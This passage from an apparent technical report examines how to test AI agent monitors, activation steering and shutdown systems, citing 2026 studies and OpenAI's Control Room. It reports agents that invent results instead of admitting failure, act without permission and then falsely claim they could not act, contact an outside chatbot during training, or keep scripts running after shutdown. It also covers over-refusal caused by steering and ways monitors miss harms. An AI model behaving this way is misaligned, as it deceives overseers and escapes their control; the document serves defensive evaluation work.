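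The advantage held up in live runs on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over whenever the controller handed off. A controller that acted on predicted failure handed over 48% of tasks and succeeded on 37%. One trained on the results of the different actions handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. Handing over every task succeeded on 40%. But Zhang and colleagues set the penalty for a failure equal to the reward for a success, and by that measure the best controller was only slightly better than quitting every task immediately. The benefit was also small on two question-answering benchmarks, where the intervention only had the same model check its answer.

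### Benchmarks that count an early alarm as prevention

Many benchmarks for agent monitors never carry out the intervention. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor that decides before each of an agent's steps whether to continue, ask the user or stop. The paper evaluates the monitor on recorded runs in which a language model has marked the last step at which intervening could still prevent the harm, and counts the harm as prevented if the monitor intervenes at or before that step.

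By this count, the larger version of the monitor prevents at most 78% of harmful runs, assuming that the marked steps are right. The true figure could be lower because these recordings, like the replays described earlier, can't show what an agent would do after being stopped, and asking the user doesn't prevent harm if the user says yes. If half the interventions worked, the figure would be 39%.

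The larger version also raises false alarms on 25% of safe runs. A smaller version does so on 20%, and catches 72% of harmful runs in time. The benchmark's overall score, which weights detection and false alarms equally, ranks the larger version slightly higher. With the office agent's figures and 5 units of harm, the smaller version does better. Even if every stop worked, the larger version's false-alarm rate would be above its break-even rate of 22%, while the smaller version's would be just below its own, 20.3%. The tasks are different, so this isn't a forecast for either monitor, but it shows that no single score can show which one is better for every user.

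*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures timing in more detail, using model-written runs of coding agents that turn rogue at a known step. Its early intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alarm comes at the first rogue step or up to three steps later. An earlier alarm doesn't count, because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong. The paper also reports the average number of steps between the first rogue step and the alarm, and the share of the remaining rogue text that an alarm would keep from being executed.

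Detectors with similar detection rates can have very different early intervention rates. A language-model judge detected 95% of rogue runs, and a set of 847 text patterns detected 86%. But the judge's early intervention rate was 0.89, while the patterns' was 0.23, about the same as the 0.24 that an alarm at a random step would score. On average, the patterns fired five steps too early, on harmless code, and they flagged 78% of clean runs.

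The two benchmarks can disagree about the same alarm. Suppose the office agent's only unauthorised step is the call that sends the folder.

| When the alarm comes | Scoring by Gu and colleagues | Early intervention according to Felicia and colleagues | Result if stopping works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps before the call | Prevented | No | Folder stays in the firm |
| Before the call runs | Prevented | Yes | Folder stays in the firm |
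| Two steps after the call | Not prevented | Yes | Folder is gone |

A three-step window suits attacks that unfold gradually, but not an action that does all its damage at once. Counting the text saved has the same weakness. If the agent sends the folder at step 10 of 20 and the alarm comes at step 11, the alarm would save 10 of the 11 steps from step 10 onward, or 91% of the text if the steps are equally long, even though the folder has already been sent.

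Any measure of alarm timing also needs a comparison with alarms raised at random times, which Felicia and colleagues provide. In the robot tests with OpenVLA-OFT, a random alarm came after the last recoverable state in about 73% of the failures that had a recoverable state. Late alarms in these tests can therefore reflect how early recovery becomes impossible as much as how slow the monitor is.

### Three ways to test the action

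The test that takes the least work is replaying recorded runs, which gives most of the inputs to the break-even formula: the detection rate, false-alarm rate, alarm times and run lengths. Because replay doesn't show what happens when someone acts on an alarm, the firm can use it to rule out an intervention but not to approve one. If the false-alarm rate exceeds the break-even rate even when we assume that every stop works, the firm can reject that combination of alarm and action without further tests.

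Branching from saved states tests the action itself. The firm runs its agent in a copy of the office, with simulated recipients, and saves the full state whenever an alarm fires. It then continues from that point several times with the block and several times without it. Because both versions share the same past, differences between tasks can't distort the comparison. Repeating each branch shows how much of the difference is luck. When Zhang and colleagues repeated actions five times at 72 points in ALFWorld, the best action changed at only 4% of them. An agent with less predictable outcomes might need many more repeats.

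The main difficulty is restoring the state completely. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replayed 3,000 saved states and reproduced the robot's recorded movements exactly each time. But in a further check with the random disturbances switched off, they found that restored runs in tests with sensor noise didn't receive the same observations as the originals. They corrected the software and repeated those branches. An office agent's text history is easy to restore, but its mailbox, file permissions and calendar must also return to the same moment. Real clients' reactions can't be restored, so the result is only as realistic as the copied environment.

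Branching also takes more computing. Running both actions took Zhang and colleagues about twice as much computing as only letting the agent continue. In a separate test with four actions, running only the quarter of the extra branches where the outcome was most uncertain kept 92% of the improvement.

Random assignment works with real users and clients. When the first alarm in a run fires, the system decides at random whether to act on alarms for the rest of that run or only record them. It decides once per run because acting on one alarm affects whether later ones occur. The firm then compares unauthorised actions, completed tasks and costs between the two groups of runs. Vasudev and colleagues randomised the steps at which they intervened, which tests the critic's timing, but they didn't withhold action on real alarms at random.

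Suppose blocking would prevent half of the unauthorised actions that the office probe flags. Among runs with an alarm, the share with an unauthorised action would fall from 64% to 32%. In 1,000 runs, about 125 have an alarm, and the 95% interval for this 32-point reduction would be about 17 points either way. If the firm randomised whole runs before any alarm, rather than randomising at the alarm, it would need about 2.6 times as many runs for the same relative precision, because most runs would have no alarm and would only add noise.

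Random assignment requires the firm to knowingly let some flagged actions through. That may be acceptable if the worst outcome is a misplaced calendar entry, but not if it is a leaked client file. For dangerous actions, the firm can randomly assign each alarm to one of two responses, such as asking the user or stopping the run. The firm can then learn which response works better without ignoring any alarms, but not how either compares with doing nothing. It would have to get that comparison from branches in the simulated office.

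## Testing inside the deployed agent and after each model update

Developers usually set the strength of steering in chat tests, where the model writes one reply to one message. A setting that worked in chat needs a new test in the agent, because an agent reads a long prompt that describes its tools, works through many steps and rereads its own earlier output, and the intervention may act at every step. A tester can discard a bad chat reply, but an agent may send an email or change a file permission that later steps rely on. An agent can also fail in ways a chat model can't, such as writing a malformed tool call that never runs.

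### Steering strengths set in chat

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, measured how much of a steering effect carries over from chat to an agent. Each harmful request appeared once as a plain chat message and once in ReAct, a common agent format in which the model alternates between a written thought, a tool call and the tool's result. Steering made the models comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. The transfer ratio is

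T = (effect of steering in the agent) / (effect of steering in chat).

If a push raises compliance by 20 percentage points in chat and by 40 in the agent, T is 2.

| Model | T | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.00 | 1.68 to 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.41 | 1.14 to 1.77 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.66 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.55 |
| Starling-7B | 1.14 | 0.92 to 1.43 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

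Steering toward refusal, which is closer to a safety intervention, varied even more. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering that made the model refuse some harmless requests in chat had at least 3.7 times the effect in the agent, which refused nearly all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, only about 6% of the chat effect remained in the agent. A firm that chose the steering strength from chat tests could therefore make the Qwen agent useless and leave the Llama agent almost unchanged.

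The added vector itself hardly faded. In all three models where Pinto measured it, its strength in the late layers of the agent was 83% to 116% of its strength in chat. Checking that the vector is still present in the activations therefore doesn't show that steering still works.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the ReAct format instructions caused almost all of the change, before any tool had returned a result. Adding the list of tools or a real tool call made no measurable difference. A less thorough check on Gemma and Yi suggested the same. Rewriting an agent's prompt format could therefore change the effect of steering even if the model and tools stay the same.

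Pinto's agent had one tool, a lookup that always returned the same value, so the experiment can't show what happens over a long session. It also scored what the agent wrote, not which actions it took. The model reread the whole transcript at each turn, whereas many systems store intermediate results from earlier turns to save computation. In those systems, steered values carry over into later turns, and Pinto cites work by Kang and colleagues in which this weakened steering over long dialogues.

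A later version of the paper measures how far the curve of effect against strength shifts between chat and agent. It also lists errors in the record of the controls. For example, the researchers had planned to continue with a direction only if it beat random ones in chat, but their code checked only the size of its effect. Correcting the fitted curves for the effect of random directions changed the conclusions in three of eight cases, so the individual ratios are less certain than their intervals suggest. The models differ so much that the case for measuring the effect in the agent itself doesn't depend on any single ratio.

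### Five trait directions with one main effect

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a larger agent, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, using directions built from probes for five traits: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The agent attempted each of 50 tasks once without steering and once under each of 35 combinations of direction, strength and tokens steered, for a total of 1,800 runs.

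Without steering, 78% of the agent's tool calls were questions to the user. Steering with the autonomy direction at strength 2 cut these questions from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. At strength 5, however, the agent called no tools in any task, so the office firm would record no failures if it counted only unauthorised actions.

All five directions, including the one for deference, made the agent less likely to ask the user. Yap concludes that they mainly move one common disposition, to act or to ask, even though the directions are nearly perpendicular. The evidence for this is weaker for persistence and risk calibration. These two directions had the largest effects on Yap's autonomy score, but that score is 1 whenever the agent asks no questions, so an agent that does nothing gets the top score. Neither direction clearly changed how many other tools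 the agent called, while the other three did make it act more. Yap also acknowledges that the autonomy and deference scores are defined as opposites.

Yap steered only toward more of each trait, so the experiment doesn't show whether the opposite push would restore caution.

The office firm should record which actions its agent takes, not just how many. Under the autonomy direction, the share of tool calls that executed code rose from 0% to 48%, while the direction for tool use produced mostly web searches. The agent was more active under both directions, but running code can do far more damage than searching the web.

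The effect also depended on which tokens Yap steered. The autonomy direction worked when Yap applied it while the model processed its prompt, but had no detectable effect when applied only while the model generated its response. Yap attributes this to the model's unusual architecture, so it may not hold for other models. The claim card should still specify which tokens to steer, since a change in the serving software could alter which ones are steered even if the direction and its strength stay the same.

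### Steering a deceptive agent toward honesty

Some agent experiments have had clearly positive results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, gave a Qwen3-14B agent tasks it couldn't complete because, for example, a file was missing or a tool was broken. The test set had 250 honest runs, in which the agent reported the problem, and 250 deceptive runs, in which it guessed or invented a result.

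A detector used the agent's activations to predict deception before the agent had committed to being honest or deceptive, with an AUROC of about 0.9. When it predicted deception, the system steered the agent along the mean difference between activations from honest and deceptive runs. At a steering strength of 2.0, the share of honest outcomes rose from 50.0% to 71.6%.

| Run without steering | Flagged and steered | Honest afterwards | Deceptive afterwards | Invalid afterwards |
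|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive (250) | 216 | 121 | 88 | 7 |
| Honest (250) | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

Honesty peaked at strength 2.0. At 2.5, deception fell further, but more runs ended in an invalid outcome. A developer who measured only deception would have picked 2.5, which produced fewer honest runs.

The 13 honest runs that became deceptive matter more in ordinary use than in this test, where half the runs were deceptive. The intervention corrected 48% of all deceptive runs and made 5% of all honest ones deceptive. If these rates carried over to 1,000 runs, 100 of them deceptive, it would correct about 48 runs and make about 47 honest ones deceptive.

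Li and colleagues compared steering strengths on the full test set, so the result at 2.0 is the best of several on the same runs and may be slightly too high. They also report no results for steering with random directions, so some of the 121 corrections could come from simply disturbing the agent at a point where it might have acted either honestly or deceptively. The direction probably contributed, though, because 56% of the steered deceptive runs became honest while only 27% of the steered honest runs became deceptive.

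### Following the agent to the end of the task

Fayyazi and colleagues designed their test to detect both postponed violations and lost work. Each of their 24 task templates has two versions that differ in one fact, such as a line of policy or the status of a ticket. That fact makes a critical action unauthorised in the first version and permitted in the second. An intervention that makes the agent less likely to act, whether or not it has permission, will do well on the first version and badly on the second.

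The experiment covered four open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters: Gemma-4, gpt-oss, Muse and Qwen3.8. Each model resumed earlier runs from just before an unauthorised action, with and without the intervention. Each also resumed authorised runs at the critical action under the same two conditions.

Steering every turn reduced violations but blocked legitimate work in two models. The share of authorised turns in which the agent did the work or asked for approval fell from 89% to 58.5% in Gemma-4 and from 84% to 35% in Qwen3.8. When the system steered only after an alarm, the share was 81.5% in Gemma-4 and 80% in Qwen3.8.

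With one such steered turn, Gemma-4's violations in that turn fell from 41% to 5.5%. But over the next six turns, 70% of the initially prevented violations happened after all. The figure was about 60% for Qwen3.8 and Muse, and 16% for gpt-oss. A test that ended after the steered turn would have counted these delayed violations as prevented.

The researchers therefore checked every proposed action. One version of the system steered after every alarm, while the other steered after the first alarm and referred later ones to an approver. The table gives the share of runs with a violation by the end and, for the version with an approver, the share of authorised tasks completed.

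| Model | Violations, steering on every alarm | Violations, steering then asking | Authorised tasks completed, steering then asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 68% → 15% | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 5% | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% |
| Muse | 38% → 17% | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% |
| gpt-oss | 77% → 63% | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% |

This is the strongest evidence so far that an intervention built on a probe can stop an agent from taking unauthorised actions. The results cover both later steps and legitimate work, and the researchers registered the tests in advance. How much the intervention helps depends heavily on the model, since most violations remained in gpt-oss.

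The high starting rates come from restarting runs at points where the agent had already gone wrong once. In fresh runs, the four models acted without authorisation in only 2% to 13% of episodes, so a firm would see a smaller absolute drop.

The main test also simulated the approver, which applied the task's true permission rule, whereas real approvers make mistakes. A language model in this role blocked legitimate work when the researchers told it to deny unclear cases. When it could pass those cases to a person instead, it kept the benefit, and the person saw a quarter of the requests. The researchers tested this on recorded requests, not in live runs.

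They also tried triggering the steering with a text monitor that read the agent's reasoning. At the same false-alarm rate, the text monitor prevented about as many violations in the first steered turn as the probe did. But the probe took less than a tenth of a second per check, while the text monitor took 33 seconds.

### Side effects to measure

The office firm's claim card already limits the drop in completed tasks, but needless questions may not lower the completion rate if users answer them all. For steering, the firm therefore also needs to count refusals and needless questions on tasks the agent has permission to do. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) cites several earlier papers in which steering caused excessive refusals and made models less useful.

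Invalid actions include tool calls the software can't read, calls with missing details and runs that end without attempting the task. The firm should count them with and without the intervention. In Fayyazi and colleagues' test, 26% of Qwen3.8's turns at the decision point were unreadable in both versions, so not all of them could be blamed on steering. An invalid call also shouldn't count as a prevented violation, because the agent may correct the format on its next attempt.

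Harm can move to a later step, as it did in Gemma-4, or to another tool, so the firm has to check whether the files left the office by any route.

Harm can also move into the agent's final report. Fayyazi and colleagues found that agents sometimes act without permission and then ask for permission as if they hadn't acted yet. If the approver says no, the agent reports that it couldn't complete the task, even though it has already acted. After such late requests, 70% of reports were false, compared with 8% after other violations. The office firm's intervention makes the agent ask the user, so the system should send the request itself, before the action runs, and log the order of events. In the experiment, steering followed by asking reduced the share of runs with a misreported violation from 9.6% to 1.1% across three models, so preventing the action didn't just produce more false reports.

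A side effect may appear only when someone is trying to manipulate the model. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four chat models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife. They checked whether the steering affected the models' general abilities, their refusals of harmful requests, and those refusals when the request came with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training.

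All five steering methods were designed or adapted to preserve refusals of harmful requests. Steering changed the share of safe replies to ordinary harmful requests by −10 to +5 percentage points. When the requests included a jailbreak, the share fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, by 5 to 30 points. Steering Llama-8B along the mean difference lowered it from 97% to 93% on ordinary harmful requests and from 55% to 27% with a jailbreak. A language model judged the harmfulness of the replies, and the largest steered model had 8 billion parameters, but the drop with a jailbreak was consistent.

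The office firm can adapt the three checks to its agent. If it steers the agent to ask fewer needless questions, it should check that the agent still writes good emails, still asks before sharing a client's folder, and still asks when an incoming email falsely claims that the manager has approved the transfer.

### Releasing the intervention in stages

Even a good simulation leaves out some of what real users do, so the firm should introduce the intervention gradually. The numbers below continue the invented office example, with 20,000 runs a month.

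For a month, the probe scores real runs, but its alarms trigger no action and existing safeguards stay in place. If alarms occur at the rates seen in testing, about 2,500 runs should have one. Reviewers read random samples of runs with and without alarms. The system can also generate a steered version of a flagged step without executing it. This shows whether steering produces unreadable calls or changes the agent's decision at that step, but not what the agent would do next.

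Next, the firm turns the intervention on in a random 5% of runs, or 1,000 a month. It decides beforehand what will stop the trial, such as a sharp rise in unfinished tasks. If runs share files or notes, one run's changes could affect another, so the firm should assign whole teams instead of single runs and count each team as one independent unit.

At a normal task completion rate of 90%, the 95% interval for a change in that rate at this stage is about 1.9 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect a collapse, but 1.9 points is a large share of the firm's 3-point limit.

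Expanding the intervention to 20% of runs narrows the interval to about 1 point either way, so the firm can check the limit properly before expanding further. Rare harms need even more runs, so each stage should continue until it has produced the number of cases the claim requires, even if early results look good.

The firm should keep a comparison group by permanently leaving the intervention off in a small random share of runs, because an intervention that works removes the events the firm needs to check its detector. Suppose the probe detects 80% of unauthorised actions and the system blocks every call it flags. The only unauthorised actions that still go through are the ones the probe missed, so engineers who measure its detection rate on those actions will get 0%. Runs with the intervention on would also be a distorted sample for retraining the probe.

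When the intervention blocks actions, reviewers can partly solve this by judging the blocked attempts. Steering may keep the agent from making the attempt at all, which leaves reviewers nothing to judge. If alarms later become rarer, reviewers can count unauthorised actions in the comparison group to see whether the agent has improved or the probe no longer detects the behaviour.

A comparison group of 1,000 runs a month would contain about 100 unauthorised actions, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about 8 percentage points. As in the randomised test, the firm can't let a client folder leak, but it can see what the unsteered agent tries to do by holding every outside transfer in this group until a person approves it. Only the first attempt in each run is a reliable measurement, because a denial changes what the agent does afterwards.

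Fayyazi and colleagues' paired runs serve the same purpose in a simulation, since both runs in a pair start from the same point, one with the intervention and one without it. These runs can supplement a live comparison group, but they can't show whether real tasks have changed.

### What to test again after a change

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) trained probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models without changing the probes. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes requests, and personal data, and to distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones that resemble them.

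Some updates used quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to reduce computation. Others used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights. Duan counted how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05 and how often it ended below 0.70.

| Update | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
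| LoRA fine-tuning of a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for the personal-data probe, but in only 8% for the probe that separates dangerous requests from safe lookalikes. These figures are rough because the 2,520 cases reuse the same two models and a handful of fine-tuning runs, but they are still a good reason to retest a probe after any fine-tuning.

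The updated models usually still encoded the information, but along a different direction. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

Duan tested only detection, so repairing a probe doesn't show the firm whether steering still works. A stable AUROC doesn't mean the old alarm threshold still works, because an update can shift all the scores together. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examines whether an intervention survives fine-tuning.

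New tasks can require a new test even if the model stays the same. Fayyazi and colleagues' original probe missed attacks in which planted instructions seemed to come from the user, because the agent treated those instructions as authorized. After the researchers recalibrated the probe on 29 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, the original steering cut the rate of successful attacks on 68 new tasks from 11.7% to 5.7% in Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% in gpt-oss. Only the detector needed changing in that case, whereas Pinto found that the effect of steering changed while the direction remained readable. The firm has to test both the detector and the steering because either can change without the other.

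| Change | Why the old result may not hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New or fine-tuned model | Both the probe and the steering may behave differently | Everything on the claim card |
| Quantised model | Detection usually survives, but the effect of steering may not | Probe and threshold on stored runs, then a smaller test of outcomes and side effects |
| New system prompt or agent format | The same push can have a much larger or smaller effect | Steering strength, threshold, outcomes and side effects |
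| New tool | The agent may reach the same result by a route nobody blocks | Detection, outcomes and displaced harm on tasks that use the tool |
| New kind of task or attack | The probe may not fire | Calibration and detection, then outcomes |
| New threshold | The intervention acts on different runs | False alarms per run, outcomes and side effects |
| New serving software | It may steer different tokens or reuse steered values | Steering effect and invalid actions over long sessions |

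The firm can start with the cheapest test, scoring a fixed set of labelled runs with the updated model. If the probe fails, the engineers can repair it before paying for agent runs. If it passes, they still need to run the stress set and the ordinary tasks with and without the intervention.

Until those tests are finished, the firm should keep using the previous version or have a person approve outside transfers. If it rents the model from another company, it should also ask for a fixed version and advance notice of updates, so that it knows when to retest.

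## Building the assurance case for the whole protective chain

The office firm now has separate results for its probe, its block and their side effects. To decide whether the agent may keep working with real clients, someone has to combine them into one argument, which engineers call an assurance case or safety case. In 2024, Anthropic adopted a definition from AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, which describes a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

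*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses the phrase "acceptably safe" because no agent is perfectly safe. The firm therefore has to say how much harm it accepts. Suppose its limit is an unauthorised action in 3% of ordinary office runs.

### Five claims and what would defeat them

The argument that blocking keeps the agent within this limit rests on five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
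|---|---|---|
| The detector fires | Detection and false-alarm rates per run, at a threshold fixed in advance | A common kind of unauthorised action that the probe misses |
| The signal arrives in time | Time between the alarm and the last moment when acting still helps | Alarms that come after the folder has left |
| The action takes effect | Staged attempts, checked against the mail server and folder permissions | Another tool or script that reaches the same result |
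| The outcome improves | Runs with and without the intervention, judged without the probe's scores | Violations that merely happen later |
| Side effects stay within limits | Completed tasks, needless questions and invalid calls | An interval whose unfavourable end exceeds the limit |

If a good experiment confirms the fourth claim, the first three are nearly unnecessary for common harms on the tested tasks. But the engineers still need them to work out what to repair when the outcome is poor, and the firm needs them for harms too rare to count. If the agent leaks a client's whole archive once in 100,000 runs, no practical comparison will show whether blocking helps, so the firm has to rely on staged leaks that test each link.

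The third claim means something different for each kind of action.

| Action | What has to happen | How to test it | A common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission block | The transfer doesn't happen by any route | Try it by email, sharing link and script | A second tool has the same access |
| Human escalation | The right person sees the real action and decides correctly in time | Mix known good and bad requests into the approver's queue | The approver sees only the agent's summary |
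| Rollback | Everything the run changed returns to its earlier state | Compare files, permissions and mailboxes with a saved copy | An email has already gone out |
| Shutdown | The agent and everything it started stop | Shut it down while background jobs are running | A script keeps copying files |

### Multiplying along the chain

Let p be the share of runs that go bad without the intervention, d the detection rate, and a the share of correctly flagged runs in which the action prevents the harm. The share of runs that still go bad is

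p × (1 − d × a).

In the running example, p is 10% and d is 80%. Suppose the action works half the time.

| Version | Detection | Action works | Bad runs prevented | Runs still bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from detection alone | 80% | 100% (assumed) | 80% | 2% |
| The actual chain | 80% | 50% | 40% | 6% |
| With a perfect detector | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| With a better action | 80% | 90% | 72% | 2.8% |

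Perfecting the detector would cut the rate of bad runs by only one more percentage point, while improving the action would cut it by 3.2 points and bring the firm under its 3% limit. A team that reports only AUROC would probably work on the detector.

The action's success depends on both timing and effect. Suppose 62.5% of correct alarms come in time, and the block works in 80% of those cases. The action then succeeds for 50% of correct alarms, as before. A block that never failed would still leave 5% of runs bad, because it can't help when the alarm comes too late. To fix the timing, the firm would have to check each transfer before it goes out.

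Multiplying the success rates of the two links also compounds their uncertainty. Suppose the engineers take 100 runs that go bad without the intervention and repeat them with it. The probe fires on 80, and the block prevents the harm in 40 of those 80. To be 95% confident in both links at once, the firm can use a 97.5% lower confidence limit for each, which gives 71% for detection and 39% for the action. Their product is 27%. Counting the 40 successes out of 100 directly gives a 95% lower limit of about 32%. The firm should test the whole chain at once where it can, and use the separate rates to find the weak link.

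### Sensors, logic and valves

Chemical plants have long treated protection as a chain. A sensor measures something such as pressure, a logic unit determines whether action is needed, and a final element, often a valve, carries out the action. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industry, requires periodic tests of all three parts, because a valve can stick even when the pressure reading is correct.

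As a hypothetical example, suppose the sensor fails on 0.5% of the occasions when the plant needs it, the logic on 0.1% and the valve on 2%. If the failures are independent, the chain fails on about 2.6% of occasions. A perfect sensor would reduce this only to 2.1%.

In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) put language-model agents into a simulated chemical plant with this kind of protection. The agents respond to faults with actions such as starting a spare pump or reducing the feed. The researchers can have a validator check each proposed action before it is carried out. Separately, 11 protective interlocks override the plant's controls when a pressure, temperature or liquid level passes a fixed limit. The agents can't change these limits or bypass the interlocks, which stay active whichever validator the researchers choose, even if they use none.

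Even when an interlock works correctly, the equipment may not carry out its command. In one fault, the valve that vents hydrogen can open to only 20%. When the pressure gets too high, the interlock commands the valve to open fully, but it can't open any further. The simulator therefore records the ordinary controls' requests, the agent's requests, the interlocks' commands and what the equipment does. The office firm could similarly log the agent's request, the monitor's decision, the command to the mail server and the server's final state.

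The interlocks limit the damage from a bad decision but don't make it harmless. Six of the 11 shut down the plant, at an assumed cost of $20,000 each time. In one test with a leaking drum, an agent without a validator lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant shut down after about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when no agent intervened.

The interlocks in these tests have an advantage over real ones because they read the simulated plant's true state, while real sensors can drift or break. So the experiment supports keeping a protective layer outside the agent's control, but it doesn't measure how reliable that layer would be in a real plant.

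For the office agent, the equivalent would be a fixed rule in the mail server that holds every client folder addressed outside the firm until a person approves it. The rule would apply whether or not the probe fires. It would delay legitimate transfers, so it needs the same side-effect tests as the probe's block.

### When the parts fail together

The chain calculation is correct only if a is the block's success rate in the runs that the detector catches. Suppose the detector catches 80 of 100 bad runs, and the engineers trigger the block by hand in all 100 and find that it works in 50. Multiplying 80% by 50% suggests that the detector and block together would prevent 40 bad runs, but that estimate may be too high or too low. They would prevent 50 if the block fails in all 20 runs that the detector misses, and only 30 if it works in all 20.

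A more dangerous error arises when one model both carries out the task and checks it. Suppose the firm replaces its probe with a second copy of the agent's model. In recorded runs from other agents, this copy detects 80% of unauthorised actions. But the office agent often takes unauthorised actions because of misleading input, such as a forged approval in an email. The copy reads the same email and may make the same mistake. If it detects only 30% of the unauthorised actions that its own model takes, 7% of runs stay bad even if every block works. Based on the detection rate from other agents, the firm would have expected 2%.

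Adding another check by the same model may not help. Suppose 20 of 100 bad runs contain a forged approval that fools every copy of the model, and every copy catches the other 80. Two checks together still miss all 20, not the 4 we would expect from multiplying their 20% miss rates. To find out what a second safeguard adds, the firm has to test it on runs that the first one missed.

Vyas and Mercangöz tested several validators, including a judge that used the same model as the agent, a simulation that ran the plant 30 minutes ahead, and written rules that checked the agent's evidence, authority and procedures. The table shows how many of 20 fault scenarios ended in a plant stop, compared with 18 without an agent.

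| Model | No validator | Same-model judge | Simulation | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 |

The judge made little difference or did harm in most rows. Vyas and Mercangöz warn that two calls to the same model may share errors, but they didn't test a judge built on a different model, so the results can't show that shared errors were the cause. They also ran each scenario only once per configuration, so a difference of one or two stops could easily be luck. Llama's improvement from 13 stops to 7 is more convincing, but the written rules came with a different form for the agent to fill in and different feedback, so the checking may not explain all of the improvement.

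Using a different model as the checker doesn't guarantee independence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that the model may rely on the same incomplete record as the agent. A human approver may have to judge from a summary that the agent wrote. Both need the same direct evidence as the firm's graders.

Safeguards can also share equipment. If the probe's alarm and the block run on one server, a crash disables both. The firm has to decide how the system should respond to such a crash, and test that response by switching the server off during a run.

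### A shutdown system and its clock

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a shutdown system that the company introduced in November 2026 for its research. Every job that uses a model gets an identifier. Whenever the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. A researcher or monitor can stop a job by cancelling its authorisation. If Control Room goes down, all requests fail. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, from the Russian outlet The Insider, reports that this last protection was already active for research on OpenAI's most advanced models, with the rest to follow within days.

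*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI put the stop in the software that runs the models because the code for individual research jobs changes often and many teams write it. This central stop has fewer parts to check than one that depended on each job's own code, which would need a new test after every change.

According to OpenAI, model output ends within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. That figure supports only the claim that the action takes effect. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports much slower targets, which OpenAI announced in August, for the earlier links in the chain. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaced. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false before they were expected to pause the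 activity.

If each step took its full allowance, the model could continue for just over an hour. The shutdown would take 35 seconds, less than 1% of that time, so making it instant would barely shorten the total. Letting a monitor stop the job directly, which Control Room allows, could save the half hour of human review, but false alarms would then stop legitimate research too.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying research process can keep running after the model's output stops. For example, a script that the agent has already launched might continue copying files. CIOL also notes that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results, how often it has used the system, or how many false alerts led to a stop, so outsiders can check the design of the assurance case but not much of its evidence.

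There is some evidence that the detector works. In September, a model in training contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI says its monitor caught this. One success shows that the monitor can catch a real incident, but not what fraction of real incidents it catches.

### What published work on agents documents

Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about systems that act through tools and recorded which safeguards a reader could clearly identify. The documents were 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and engineering notes.

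| Function | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 | 15 |
| Monitoring or logs | 37 | 23 |
| Escalation | 7 | 43 |
| Checkpoint before an important action | 6 | 40 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 |

Under the criteria, a second call to the same model didn't automatically count as an independent validator, and retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery. A document that mentioned human review received only partial credit if it left out when the review happened and which actions it covered.

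More than two of the 63 deployed agents may be able to undo their mistakes, since many of the papers had other aims and some systems may have unpublished safeguards. The figures are also limited because one person did the main coding on a sample chosen for its detail. That choice of sample should have made safeguards easier to find, but a reader still couldn't reconstruct most of them. A firm that buys an agent therefore can't expect to build its assurance case from published documents and will have to ask the supplier for test results.

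### What the law and developers ask for

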